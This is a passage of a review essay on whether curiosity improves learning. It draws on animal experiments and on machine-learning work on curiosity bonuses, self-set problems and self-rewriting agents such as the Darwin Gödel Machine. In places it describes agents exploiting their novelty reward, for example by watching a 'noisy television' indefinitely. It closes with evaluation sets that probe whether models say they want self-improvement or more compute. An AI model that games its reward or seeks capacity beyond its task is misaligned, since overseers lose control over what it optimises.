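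## Experiments with animals on exploration and learning ability

To test whether curiosity makes children more intelligent, researchers would have to make a randomly chosen group more curious without changing anything else about them. Nobody can do this, but researchers have come closer with mice. Animal experiments can also help show whether humans are as unusual as they seem in wanting to know things and to be more able.

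### Information that animals can't use

In 2009, the neuroscientists Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let thirsty monkeys choose between two coloured targets. Whichever target a monkey chose, it had an equal chance of getting a large or a small drink of water a few seconds later. One target was followed by a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and the other by a symbol unrelated to the drink's size. The monkeys strongly preferred the informative target, although they couldn't use the information to get more water. In 2015, Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Bromberg-Martin found that monkeys would accept less water to find out early.

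The monkeys gave up water for information they couldn't use, so they must have wanted something besides water. It may not have been knowledge, since the symbol was good news half the time and they may have just enjoyed getting that news early.

This behaviour does not require much intelligence either. In 2010, Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall gave pigeons a choice between an option that produced food 20% of the time and one that produced it 50% of the time. With the 20% option, a coloured light immediately showed whether food was coming. The pigeons preferred this option, and so got 60% less food than they could have had.

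### Novelty, questions and practice

Apes' curiosity depends strongly on where they live. Sofia Forss and colleagues (2015) showed the same unfamiliar objects to orangutans in zoos and in the wild. The zoo orangutans readily approached the objects, while the wild ones mostly kept away. Smaller wild primates can be cautious too. In *Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species*, Henke-von der Malsburg, Kappeler and Fichtel (2021) gave 114 wild-caught mouse lemurs five minutes with a new object, and 36 never touched it.

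Zoo orangutans have regular meals, no predators and plenty of spare time, so exploring is safer for them than for wild orangutans and takes less away from other activities. Human children have similar advantages. Some of the difference in curiosity between people and wild apes may therefore come from their circumstances rather than their minds.

Asking questions may be more distinctively human. David Premack taught a chimpanzee called Sarah to communicate with plastic tokens. In *The Mind of an Ape* (1983), he and Ann Premack wrote that Sarah understood questions but never asked any, unlike small children, who ask them constantly. Some trainers of other apes thought theirs did ask questions, but it is hard to tell a question from a request when the trainer has to interpret what the ape means.

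Apes look for information they need. In 2001, Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of several tubes. Apes that had not seen where it went often bent down to look through the tubes before choosing one. They looked in order to get food, so this isn't evidence of curiosity.

Apes can also prepare for the future. Nicholas Mulcahy and Call reported in 2006 that bonobos and orangutans saved a tool they would need up to 14 hours later. But saving a tool doesn't show that an animal wants to be more able. To show that, it would have to do something like practise a skill before needing it. Melissa Brinums and colleagues tested whether children do this in 2018. They told children which of several games they would later play for a reward, then left them alone with all the games. Six- and seven-year-olds tended to practise the game they had been told about, while four-year-olds did not.

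Many animals therefore seek information, including information they can't use, but only people have clearly shown that they deliberately plan to improve their abilities. Young animals improve their skills by playing, but they don't need to know that play has this effect. The children's test could be adapted for apes, since researchers can show an ape which game is coming without using language.

### General learning ability in mice

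The psychologist Louis Matzel and his group at Rutgers University have carried out the most direct experiments on exploration and learning ability. In *Individual Differences in the Expression of a “General” Learning Ability in Mice*, Matzel, Han and colleagues (2003) tested 56 genetically varied mice on five tasks. The mice had to learn to fear a signal that came before a shock, avoid a place where something unpleasant happened, find their way through a maze, tell smells apart, and swim to a hidden platform. All the mice could eventually master every task, so the researchers compared how quickly they learned.

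Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly too, and a single factor explained 38% of the differences between the mice. The factor is weaker than that figure suggests, because the largest factor would explain at least 20% even if the five tasks were completely unrelated. The average correlation between tasks was only about 0.22. But the result has held up, as the group found a general factor again in 241 mice, and in 2005 Galsworthy, Paya-Cano and colleagues found one that explained 41% of the differences among 84 mice on a different set of tasks.

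The factor also seems to involve more than forming simple associations. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* (Sauce and Matzel, 2013) describes a task in which mice learned that plastic toys came in pairs, and that when they saw one toy of a pair, they could find food under the other. The researchers then showed each mouse a toy it had never seen and let it search among several familiar toys and one unfamiliar toy. A mouse that reasoned by elimination would look under the unfamiliar toy. Success at this correlated 0.44 with general learning ability, and efficient searching in a branching maze correlated 0.60 with it.

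Matzel, Wass and Kolata (2011), in *Individual Differences in Animal Intelligence*, report that mice that ventured further into open spaces tended to learn faster. The researchers measured this exploration in an open arena, where timid mice stay near the walls, and on a raised, plus-shaped platform with two walled arms and two open ones. They also took 31 other measurements, including balance, running speed, sensitivity to pain and signs of fear. Learning ability was consistently related to exploration, but not to physical fitness or fear.

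### Making mice explore more

If exploring makes mice better at learning, making them explore more should improve their learning. The group tested this in two ways. In one, described in *Pharmacological Modulation of Stress Reactivity Dissociates General Learning Ability*, Grossman, Hale and colleagues (2007) gave mice chlordiazepoxide, a drug that reduces anxiety. The treated mice had lower levels of a stress hormone after mild stress and explored more than untreated mice, but they learned no faster on any task and, if anything, slightly more slowly. This is weak evidence against the idea, because drugs of this kind can impair memory, which could have cancelled out any benefit from exploring.

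The other experiment avoided this problem. In 2008, Kenneth Light and others in the group took mice through a series of unfamiliar places of varying complexity over 12 days. As Matzel and colleagues describe, this greatly increased the mice's exploration of another new place, and the increase lasted at least 30 days. Their overall performance on the learning tasks did not improve.

This is strong evidence against a large effect but not against a small one. Suppose exploration and learning ability have a correlation of 0.5, entirely because exploring improves learning. Raising exploration by two standard deviations would then raise learning ability by one, and an experiment with 20 mice in each group would detect this almost nine times in ten. If exploring accounted for only a quarter of the correlation, the gain would be a quarter of a standard deviation, and the same experiment would miss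 it almost nine times in ten. The effects of curiosity in the studies that followed people for years were mostly small, and experiments with mice could easily miss effects of that size.

The tasks can apparently detect improvements in learning ability. Light reports in *Working memory training increases general learning abilities in CD-1 outbred mice* that mice learned better after working memory training. Similar claims about people have often failed to hold up, so this result needs independent confirmation. If it is right, practice at a demanding mental task improved the mice's learning, while extra exploration did not.

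### Why quick learners explore more

One possible explanation for this correlation, which Grossman and colleagues suggested in 2007, is that quick learners have a stronger taste for novelty. The group later found a simpler explanation in habituation, the process by which an animal gets used to something and stops reacting to it.

If two mice like new places equally but one learns faster, the faster learner can look more adventurous. For example, each mouse might spend five minutes on the raised platform, staying in the walled arms until it is used to them and then dividing its time equally between the walled and open arms. If the faster learner takes one minute to get used to the walled arms and the slower one takes three, the faster learner will spend two minutes in the open arms and the slower one only one. The faster learner would then look twice as adventurous, even though the mice differ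 only in how fast they learn.

In *General Learning Ability Regulates Exploration Through its Influence on Rate of Habituation*, Light, Grossman and colleagues (2011) tested this explanation by measuring exploration when some mice could get used to an object or arena sooner than others, and when they could not. Learning ability and exploration were strongly correlated in the first case. The correlation was weaker when all the mice had got used to the object or arena as much as they were going to, or to the same degree. The researchers also found that exposing mice to new places made them explore more, but did not make them get used to new things any faster.

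These experiments support the idea that intelligence causes exploration, at least in mice and over a few minutes. They don't show that intelligence makes mice more curious. A more intelligent mouse may explore more because it finishes with each place sooner, without having a stronger wish to know what is in the next one.

### When exploring does improve memory

Mun, Saab and colleagues (2015) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Self-directed exploration provides a Ncs1-dependent learning bonus*. They put mice in an arena with several objects, under either dim or bright light. The mice in dim light, where mice feel safer, stood up on their hind legs to look around more often. When the researchers later moved one of the objects, only the mice that had explored in dim light paid extra attention to it, which suggests that they remembered where it had been.

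The dim light might have helped simply by making the mice less afraid. To check this, Mun and colleagues injected some mice with a small dose of botulinum toxin, which weakened their thigh muscles enough to make standing up difficult without affecting their walking. These mice also explored in dim light but didn't remember the object's position as well. This is good evidence that standing up to look around improved the mice's memory.

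But the benefit was narrow. When the researchers replaced a familiar object with a new one, all the groups noticed, including the mice in bright light and those with weakened legs. Mun and colleagues conclude that exploring at will is essential for efficient learning, but their results show only that mice learned more about the arena they had explored. Light's mice explored a series of places and then had to learn unrelated tasks. The two results are compatible, because exploring can add to what an animal knows without making it better at learning in general.

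Exploring may also briefly make the brain readier to learn. Neuroscience News' *New Experiences Enhance Learning by Resetting Key Brain Circuit* describes an experiment in which mice more easily learned a new way to get a reward if they had just explored an unfamiliar arena. A brain rhythm associated with learning became stronger while they explored and for an hour afterwards, then weakened over the next two days as the arena became familiar. This boost is useful but too brief to count as cognitive enhancement.

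### Genes and drugs that affect both

Mun and colleagues also studied a gene called *Ncs1*, which helps brain cells respond to calcium. Mice with a faulty version of the gene stood up less often and were worse at remembering where objects had been. Temporarily reducing the gene's activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, had the same two effects. When the group increased the gene's activity there in an earlier experiment, the mice explored more and remembered places better.

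These results are consistent with exploration improving memory, but *Ncs1* could also affect the two separately. Another gene, *PDE4B*, shows the same pattern. *Specific Inhibition of Phosphodiesterase-4B Results in Anxiolysis and Facilitates Memory Acquisition* describes mice with a mutation in this gene that were less anxious, explored more and formed memories more easily.

The *PDE4B* mutation increased both exploration and learning, while chlordiazepoxide and repeated visits to new places increased only exploration. This suggests that exploring more isn't enough to improve learning. The simplest explanation is that the mutation also affects learning in some way other than through exploration. Such a gene could produce a correlation between curiosity and intelligence even if neither caused the other.

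### More interesting surroundings

Upbringing can also affect both traits. Researchers often compare animals in plain cages with animals in enriched housing, which has more space, toys and things to climb. *Environmental Enrichment Improves Vestibular Oculomotor Learning in Mice* compared nine mice from each kind of housing. The enriched mice typically poked their heads into holes 49 times during a test, compared with 38 for the others, and visited the exposed centre of an arena 26 times, compared with 16. They were also better at learning to adjust their eye movements, but this is a poor test of intelligence.

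However, the effects of enriched housing vary. According to *Complex Living Conditions Impair Behavioral Inhibition but Improve Attention in Rats*, rats in complex housing got used to a new chamber faster and paid better attention, but were worse at holding back a response. *Moderate effect of early-life experience on dentate gyrus function* reports that enriched housing early in life hardly changed how young mice explored an arena.

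Even a brief experience can have lasting effects if it comes early enough. In *Neonatal Exposure to Novel Environment Enhances Hippocampal-Dependent Memory Function* (Tang, 2001), newborn rats that were briefly moved to an unfamiliar place had better memories both in infancy and as adults. Light's mice may have been too old to benefit in this way. But newborn rats are blind and can barely crawl, so Tang's rats probably didn't benefit by exploring.

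None of these experiments separates the effect of living in stimulating surroundings from the effect of choosing to explore them. The distinction matters for the enrichment hypothesis because, unlike a curious child, a laboratory mouse in a plain cage can't make its surroundings more stimulating. Light's treatment made mice more willing to explore, but it didn't give them more stimulating surroundings for the rest of their lives.

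*Emergence of Individuality in Genetically Identical Mice* (Freund et al., 2013) came closer to testing the hypothesis. The researchers kept 40 genetically identical mice together for three months in a large enclosure full of things to explore. Differences in how widely the mice roamed gradually grew, and those that roamed more grew more new cells in the hippocampus. Since the mice had the same genes and enclosure, this suggests that exploring can change the brain. But the researchers didn't decide which mice would roam, and new brain cells are not the same as greater learning ability. A better test would make a random half of the mice more exploratory, keep all of them in such an enclosure, and then measure how quickly they learned unrelated tasks.

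### Orangutans and dogs

Among captive orangutans, the more curious animals also tend to be better at solving problems. In 2017, Laura Damerius and co-authors published a study of 103 orangutans whose upbringings differed, including in how much contact they had with humans. How positively an orangutan reacted to an unfamiliar person predicted both its exploration and its success at a problem better than any other factor, including its category of upbringing. An orangutan that is interested in people may learn from them that strange objects are worth handling, and so get more practice with problems. It may also just be more willing to take part in tests that people set up.

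The same difficulty affects a study of 129 pet dogs, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024). Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues gave the dogs seven tests of mental ability and found a general factor behind five of the measures. Dogs that scored higher on this factor explored a room more actively (standardised coefficient 0.47, equivalent here to a correlation) and preferred new objects more strongly (0.46). They also needed fewer attempts to learn which of two things led to a reward, which suggests that the factor does reflect learning ability.

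These figures are about twice the typical correlation of 0.25 between curiosity and intelligence in people, but the comparison is unfair. Bognár and colleagues' statistical method removes some of the measurement error that weakens ordinary correlations. Some of their tests also favor lively dogs, even if they are no cleverer than the others. In one, a dog earned sausage by performing as many new actions as it could in two minutes, and another measured how persistently it tried to get food out of a toy.

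Animals may also do badly on tests because they are afraid. *Optimising reliability of mouse performance in behavioural testing* compared mice picked up by the tail with mice carried in a tunnel or in cupped hands. The tail-handled mice explored less, and less exploratory mice showed weaker signs of having become familiar with a stimulus. Gentler handling can improve a mouse's test results, presumably without making it more intelligent.

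Animals that explore more don't always do better on cognitive tests. In at least one test, slow-exploring chickadees outperformed fast-exploring ones. Henke-von der Malsburg and colleagues compared two species of mouse lemur and found that females of the rarer species explored most. The rarer species learned faster which shape led to food, but the other was better at getting food out of a puzzle box and at learning its way around a maze.

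### From mice to people and machines

The habituation experiments suggest another explanation for some of the human evidence. Some of the adventurous three-year-olds in Mauritius, for example, may have explored sooner because they got used to a strange room faster. Researchers could check this by letting every child settle in before measuring exploration.

The mouse experiments are less informative about whether years of curiosity make people more intelligent. A curious child can use that time to find books, friends and better ways of thinking, but Light's mice had no such opportunities. His treatment changed the mice's behaviour, but it may have done so by making them less nervous in strange places rather than more curious.

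Sauce and Matzel distinguish between what causes something and what causes differences in it. People get scurvy because they can't make vitamin C and don't eat enough of it. Since nobody can make it, the differences in who gets scurvy come from diet. Similarly, a mouse that never explored could not find the hidden platform, but if all the mice explore enough to find it, extra exploration need not explain why some learn faster. The experiments therefore don't show that a mind could do without exploration.

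This limits what these experiments imply about machines. A program that starts with no knowledge and must gather all its own experience could be like a mouse that never explores, so a reward for novelty might help it far more than extra exploration helped Light's mice. Much of the animal evidence also concerns fear of open spaces and strangers, which there is no reason to expect in a program. The distinction between knowledge and capacity does apply to programs, so one that does better in an environment it has explored may not have become a better learner.

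## Experiments that reward machines for curiosity

In a learning program, unlike a mouse, curiosity can be a single term in a formula. The usual formula for the reward at each step is:

*r* = *e* + *β* · *i*

Here *e* is the reward from the task, such as points in a game, and *i* is the intrinsic reward, which the program calculates from how new or surprising its observations are. The number *β* sets how much the intrinsic reward counts, and if it is 0, the agent learns from the task alone. Comparing two copies of an agent that differ only in *β* shows how the intrinsic reward affects learning, provided researchers run each copy several times to average out luck.

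A bonus for reaching new places should matter most when the task seldom gives a reward. A reinforcement learning agent starts by acting more or less at random, and has nothing to learn from until it gets a reward by chance. If a reward takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts. The bonus gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime.

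### Three formulas for curiosity

One approach is to reward an agent for being surprised. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for its errors in predicting what its own actions would do:

*i* = (*η*/2) · ‖φ̂(*s*′) − φ(*s*′)‖²

Here *s*′ is the next screen of the game, φ(*s*′) describes that screen as a list of numbers, and φ̂(*s*′) is the agent's prediction of that list. The bars stand for the distance between the two lists, and *η* is a scaling factor. If the agent predicts (0.2, 0.5) and the actual list is (0.6, 0.8), the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so with *η* = 1 the reward is 0.125. As the agent learns what its actions do, its errors shrink and the reward gets smaller.

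The agent predicts a description of the screen rather than every dot on it, because some things on the screen, such as leaves moving in a breeze, are almost impossible to predict. An agent that tried to predict the leaves would never stop being curious about them. Pathak and his co-authors therefore trained a network to identify the agent's action from the screens before and after it. The leaves don't help with this, so the network's description tends to leave them out.

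Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measured novelty without predicting the future at all:

*i* = ‖f̂(*s*) − f(*s*)‖²

Here f is a neural network with random settings that never change. It turns each screen into a list of meaningless numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce these numbers from the screens the agent has seen. Its errors are larger on unfamiliar screens than on familiar ones, so a large error is a sign of novelty.

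A third formula rewards learning progress. If *E* is the size of the agent's prediction errors, then:

*i* = *E*(before) − *E*(after)

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) puts the same idea in terms of data compression. An agent that discovers a regularity in its observations can store them in fewer bits, just as the law of gravity gives a short description of many falling apples. The reward is the number of bits saved. Schmidhuber says the agent maximises "the steepness of the learning curve", which is closely related to the information gain that ideal knowledge-seeking agents pursue.

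### The noisy television

These formulas can lead to very different behaviour when something is random. Suppose an agent in a maze can explore a corridor or watch a television showing static. Each visit to the corridor halves the agent's prediction error there. Each dot on the television is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, so the best prediction is always 0.5 and its squared error is always 0.25.

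| Visit | Error in the corridor | Error at the television | Progress since last visit, corridor | Progress since last visit, television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction errors visits the corridor twice. A third visit would earn it only 0.20, less than the television offers, so it then watches television forever. An agent rewarded for progress gets no reward from the television and returns to the corridor until it has little left to learn there.

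The random network is a partial solution. Because it is fixed, it always produces the same numbers for a given screen, even one showing static, so the error in predicting them can in principle keep falling.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave their agents an action that changed the channel at random. Agents rewarded for prediction errors learned to reach the goal far more slowly than in the same maze without a television, though some got there in the end. Pathak and his co-authors had earlier covered 40% of an agent's view with static, and it still learned to reach its goal. The results probably differed because Pathak's agent had no control over the static, so its description of the screen could ignore it, whereas a change of channel gives information about what the agent has just done.

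Learning progress looks like the best of the three measures, but it takes a lot of computation. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a practical way to calculate it, so most of the game experiments used one of the other two measures.

### Playing without a score

In one of Pathak's tests, an agent had to find a vest in a nine-room maze from the game *Doom*, at least 270 steps from where it started. The game gave a reward only for reaching the vest. An agent without a curiosity bonus never learned to do this, while one with the bonus succeeded every time. Agents that received random numbers in place of the bonus also never reached the vest, so the benefit did not come from just any extra reward. When the starting point was 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two-thirds of its runs and the ordinary agent in none. However, there were only three runs of each.

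Curious agents could also make progress with no task reward. Pathak's agent got through more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It learned to avoid or kill enemies because dying sent it back to the start, which was too familiar to be rewarding. The agent got stuck at a pit that required 15 to 20 precise key presses to cross, and because it never saw the other side, it had no incentive to keep trying.

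Burda's large study repeated this in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents trained without receiving the score, which the researchers used afterwards to measure their performance. The agents scored higher than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they represented the screen. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, each hit makes the pattern of bricks more complicated and harder to predict, so a curious agent scores points without aiming to. When curious agents controlled both sides in *Pong*, their rallies became so long that the software running the game broke down.

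In some games, the curious agents did worse than random play, which is itself a low standard. Burda and colleagues also point out that people design games to be interesting. A good game rewards players for reaching new places, so agents that seek novelty often score points too. That may not be true in an office or a chemical plant.

### Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* was the standard test for exploration because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The player has to climb ladders, collect keys and avoid skulls in a maze of 24 rooms. Burda's paper on random networks compared three versions of the same learning program on this and five other Atari games:

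| Game | No bonus | Prediction-error bonus | Random-network bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The random-network bonus more than tripled the score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms. It made a large difference in two of the other games, but little or none in the remaining three. Most of these experiments ran for nearly two billion frames, or about a year of continuous play at normal speed.

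The agent did much worse at *Montezuma's Revenge* with the prediction-error bonus than with no bonus, because it had found an equivalent of the noisy television. The researchers had set the game to randomly repeat the agent's previous action, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. An agent in a doorway therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the next room, so it spent its time going back and forth between the two rooms.

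With the random-network bonus, the agent often started jumping back and forth over a moving skull once it had collected all the points it knew how to get. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experiences them. The bonus also did little for long-term planning. Finishing the first level requires saving two keys for the last two doors, but using them on earlier doors earns points immediately, and the agent rarely saved them.

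### When random actions do as well

Researchers often introduce a new bonus along with a better learning program or longer training, which makes it hard to tell what caused the improvement. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) therefore added several bonuses to the same strong learning program and trained every version for 200 million frames. They compared these with an old, very simple method in which the agent usually takes the action it estimates is best and occasionally a random one.

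The simple method did badly on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the best bonus reached about 5,000 points. But on five of the six hard games it did about as well as the bonuses, and on *Gravitar* it did clearly better. On easier games the bonuses usually didn't help, and one of them made the agent worse at most games. An agent that can already find rewards loses time when it also seeks novelty.

This shows that a bonus can seem more useful than it is when researchers develop it on a single game. Some of the apparent progress in exploration had come from better learning programs, which could learn more from the rewards they found by chance. The finding is compatible with the results for the random network, because Burda's agents trained for about ten times as long, and Ali Taïga and colleagues left out some of the techniques used with the bonus.

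### Rewarding language models for unusual answers

Since 2025, researchers have added similar bonuses when training language models. Developers typically train a model to reason by having it write several solutions to a mathematics problem, checking the final answers automatically, and rewarding the correct ones. The model gets better, but its solutions also tend to become more alike, and training can't reward an unfamiliar approach that the model never tries.

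*CDE* (2025), short for "curiosity-driven exploration", gives a bonus for solutions to which the model assigns a low probability. This creates another version of the noisy-television problem, because gibberish is also improbable and could earn a large bonus. The method therefore caps the bonus at |*r*|/*κ*, where *r* is the reward for the answer and *κ* is a number the developer chooses. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and *κ* is 5, an unusual correct solution can earn up to 1.2 in total, while a wrong one earns nothing, however unusual it is. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) explains that CDE also has a second measure of curiosity. Several "critics" estimate how well a solution will turn out, and the more their estimates differ, the larger the bonus.

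The bonus reportedly raised scores on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, by about 3 percentage points compared with the same training without it. That is roughly one more correct answer out of the 30 questions in each year's competition.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) rewards solutions that differ from the model's other attempts at the same problem. It represents each attempt by a list of numbers, *h*, taken from inside the model while it writes. The bonus is:

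*i* = *h*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *h*

The matrix Σ records how many attempts point in each direction. For example, if three of four attempts use algebra and have *h* = (1, 0), and the fourth uses geometry and has *h* = (0, 1), then Σ has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, ignoring a small correction that the real method adds. Each algebraic attempt gets a bonus of 1/3, and the geometric one gets 1.

On AIME problems, a model trained with this bonus was as likely to find a correct answer in 80 attempts as a model trained without it was in 256. This helps if someone can check all the attempts. A user who asks once and can't check the answer would gain less, because more varied attempts aren't necessarily more accurate on average.

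Other methods use curiosity where nobody supplies the correct answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards a model when its lines of reasoning agree, and adds a curiosity bonus for less expected steps so that the model has different lines to compare. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) is for tasks that a program can't mark automatically. It offers two optional bonuses with a weight of only 0.1 each, one for variety and one for usefulness, which it bases on Schmidhuber's theory of compression.

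"Curiosity" has a narrow meaning in this work. These models mostly look for new ways to solve problems that someone else has set, whereas the agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* went to places they had never seen. Researchers also add the bonus to models already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so the results give little evidence about whether curiosity could have produced the knowledge in that writing.

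### Models that set their own problems

A more ambitious approach lets the learner choose what to practise. Robots did this first. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot surrounded by objects, including a ball beyond its reach. To move the ball, the robot had to push a joystick that controlled a toy crane, which could push the ball. Random arm movements almost never moved the ball, so a robot rewarded for moving it would have learned nothing for a very long time.

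The researchers instead let the robot set itself goals, such as moving its hand to the left, and practise those at which it was improving fastest. It began with hand movements, because it made the most progress there. These led it to knock the joystick, so it practised moving the joystick next, and then the crane. Within a few hours it had learned to move the ball, although nobody had told it that the ball mattered.

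In 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in a system called Absolute Zero. A model writes short computer programs and turns them into puzzles, for example by asking what a program will output. It then tries to solve the puzzles, and a computer runs the programs to check its answers. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the model's reward for setting a puzzle is:

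*i* = 1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and *i* = 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or 1

A puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one that it always or never solves earns nothing. Puzzles that are hard but possible therefore earn the most. The formula only approximates learning progress, because it measures difficulty and not improvement. If the model could set itself the task of guessing a random number from one to eight, it would earn 0.875 for a puzzle that teaches it nothing. Absolute Zero rules out the simplest version of this by rejecting programs that give different results when run again.

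This training used no problems written by people, and it raised one model's average score on tests of coding and mathematics from about 40% to 50%. The model had seven billion adjustable numbers. But its scores were only slightly lower when the researchers left out the part most relevant to curiosity, the reward for setting good puzzles, and trained it only to solve them. Most of the gain seems to have come from practising on puzzles with reliable answers, whether or not the model had learned to choose them well.

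R-Zero, a successor from later in 2025, gives the highest reward for problems on which about half of a model's attempts agree. It has no computer to check the answers, so it counts the most common answer as correct. One small model's mathematics score rose by about 6.5 percentage points. But as the problems became harder, the most common answer was wrong more often, which limits how far a model can teach itself this way.

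### Programs that rewrite their own code

The systems so far improve by practising. Schmidhuber had also imagined a program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never available in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in their *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which keeps a growing archive of programs that write code. It starts with a single program, a language model with two simple tools, and repeats these steps:

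1. Pick a program from the archive. Programs with high scores are more likely to be picked, and so are programs that have few modified versions.
2. Have the chosen program study records of its own performance, suggest an improvement, and write it into a copy of its code.
3. Test the new program on coding tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than the original.

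Curiosity here is a rule for choosing what to try next. For example, suppose each program's weight is its score divided by one plus the number of its modified versions, and its chance of being picked is proportional to that weight. A program that scores 40% and has three modified versions gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 30% and has none gets 0.30, so it is three times as likely to be picked.

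After 80 rounds, the best program solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were practical, such as adding a tool for editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts and choosing the best. The best program had scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search. A lower score on the full set is expected, because the highest scorer among 80 programs is usually lucky as well as good. The SWE-bench score may be a little too high for the same reason.

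To see whether exploration mattered, the researchers removed the archive, so that the system always modified its latest working version. It did worse on both sets of tasks, because one bad change made every later improvement harder. In the full system, scores along the line of programs that led to the winner fell twice before rising past their earlier level. This is good evidence for keeping programs that look unpromising. But removing the archive stops the system both from trying neglected programs and from going back after a mistake. Testing a system that kept the archive but always modified the highest scorer would help to separate these two effects.

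### Better learners or more skilled ones

Pathak and colleagues trained an agent in one *Doom* maze with only the curiosity reward, then moved it to a different maze with a goal. It learned the new task faster than a curious agent that had no earlier training. The first maze may have made it a better learner, or it may simply have already known how to walk down corridors without hitting walls, which both mazes require.

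Their *Mario* results are no clearer. An agent that practised on the first level and then on the second covered an average distance of 466 on the second level. An agent trained only on the second level, for slightly longer in total, averaged 456, and each figure is uncertain by more than 30. On the third level, the agent that had practised on the first did well without further training, but extra training with only the curiosity reward made it worse. It could not get past a hard section, ran out of new things to see, and gradually lost its skills. A test of general learning ability would need unrelated tasks, like those Light gave his mice.

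The Darwin Gödel Machine provides better evidence that a system improved its ability to improve. In another comparison, the researchers had the original program write all the modifications, however good the programs in the archive had become. Progress soon levelled off, while the full system continued to improve. The modified programs therefore seem to have been better at making modifications as well as at solving the test problems. Some of the gains also carried over to new conditions:

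| What changed | Original program | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| Different language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Different language model (o3-mini), SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Improved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Improved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

All of these are coding tasks. The system built better tools and working methods, which counts as self-improvement for the program as a whole, but the language model inside it never changed. Zhang and colleagues say that a future version could retrain the model too.

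Zhang's group had assumed that programs that were better at coding would also be better at rewriting their own code. In later work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, however, a program's own score was often a poor guide to how well its modified versions would do. That system therefore judges a program by all its descendants, an approach that the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as closer to the original Gödel machine.

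In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people also wrote the instructions for suggesting changes. Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, can rewrite those instructions too, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that its gains extend across different fields. If the improved instructions themselves work on unrelated tasks, that would be the clearest case so far of a machine improving its ability to learn.

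### Who supplied the curiosity

People programmed the curiosity into nearly all of these systems, as a bonus or as a rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its tools but not the rule for picking programs from the archive, and its designers chose the tests it had to do well on. A fixed loop also instructed each program to suggest a change, so the machine didn't decide whether to improve itself. Its success shows that a machine can improve itself when instructed to, but doesn't show that it wants to.

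Some systems explore without a reward for novelty. The agents in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* learned to seek information because it led to ordinary rewards later. Of the methods Ali Taïga's group tested, the one with the most consistent results across the games used only the game's own rewards. It adds random noise to an agent's network and lets training adjust the amount, though it was not the best method at *Montezuma's Revenge*. Information-seeking can also come from a simple rule. The system in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* operates phone apps and looks up information about an unfamiliar app when it is uncertain.

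Schmidhuber accepts that a sufficiently general learner would discover for itself that exploring is valuable. He still argues for building in curiosity, because discovering it could take an enormous amount of computing. The games support using curiosity as a shortcut where rewards are rare. He admits that his argument ignores the possible harm from curiosity.

Evolution may also have produced built-in rewards for curiosity. Oudeyer cites simulations in which intrinsic rewards emerged when agents were selected for reproductive success in changing environments. The researchers defined success, but they did not have to specify that the agents should be curious.

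## What language models say they want and what they do

Researchers can ask a language model what it wants, which they can't do with a mouse. In 2022, Ethan Perez and co-authors at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a large collection of test questions for this purpose, many written by a language model. A copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes sets called "desire-to-be-more-intelligent", "desire-for-self-improvement" and "desire-for-recursive-self-improvement". Other sets test whether a model says it wants more training data, computing power or parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its network). Researchers could use these questions to help separate a wish for knowledge from a wish for capacity, although more data tends to give a model both.

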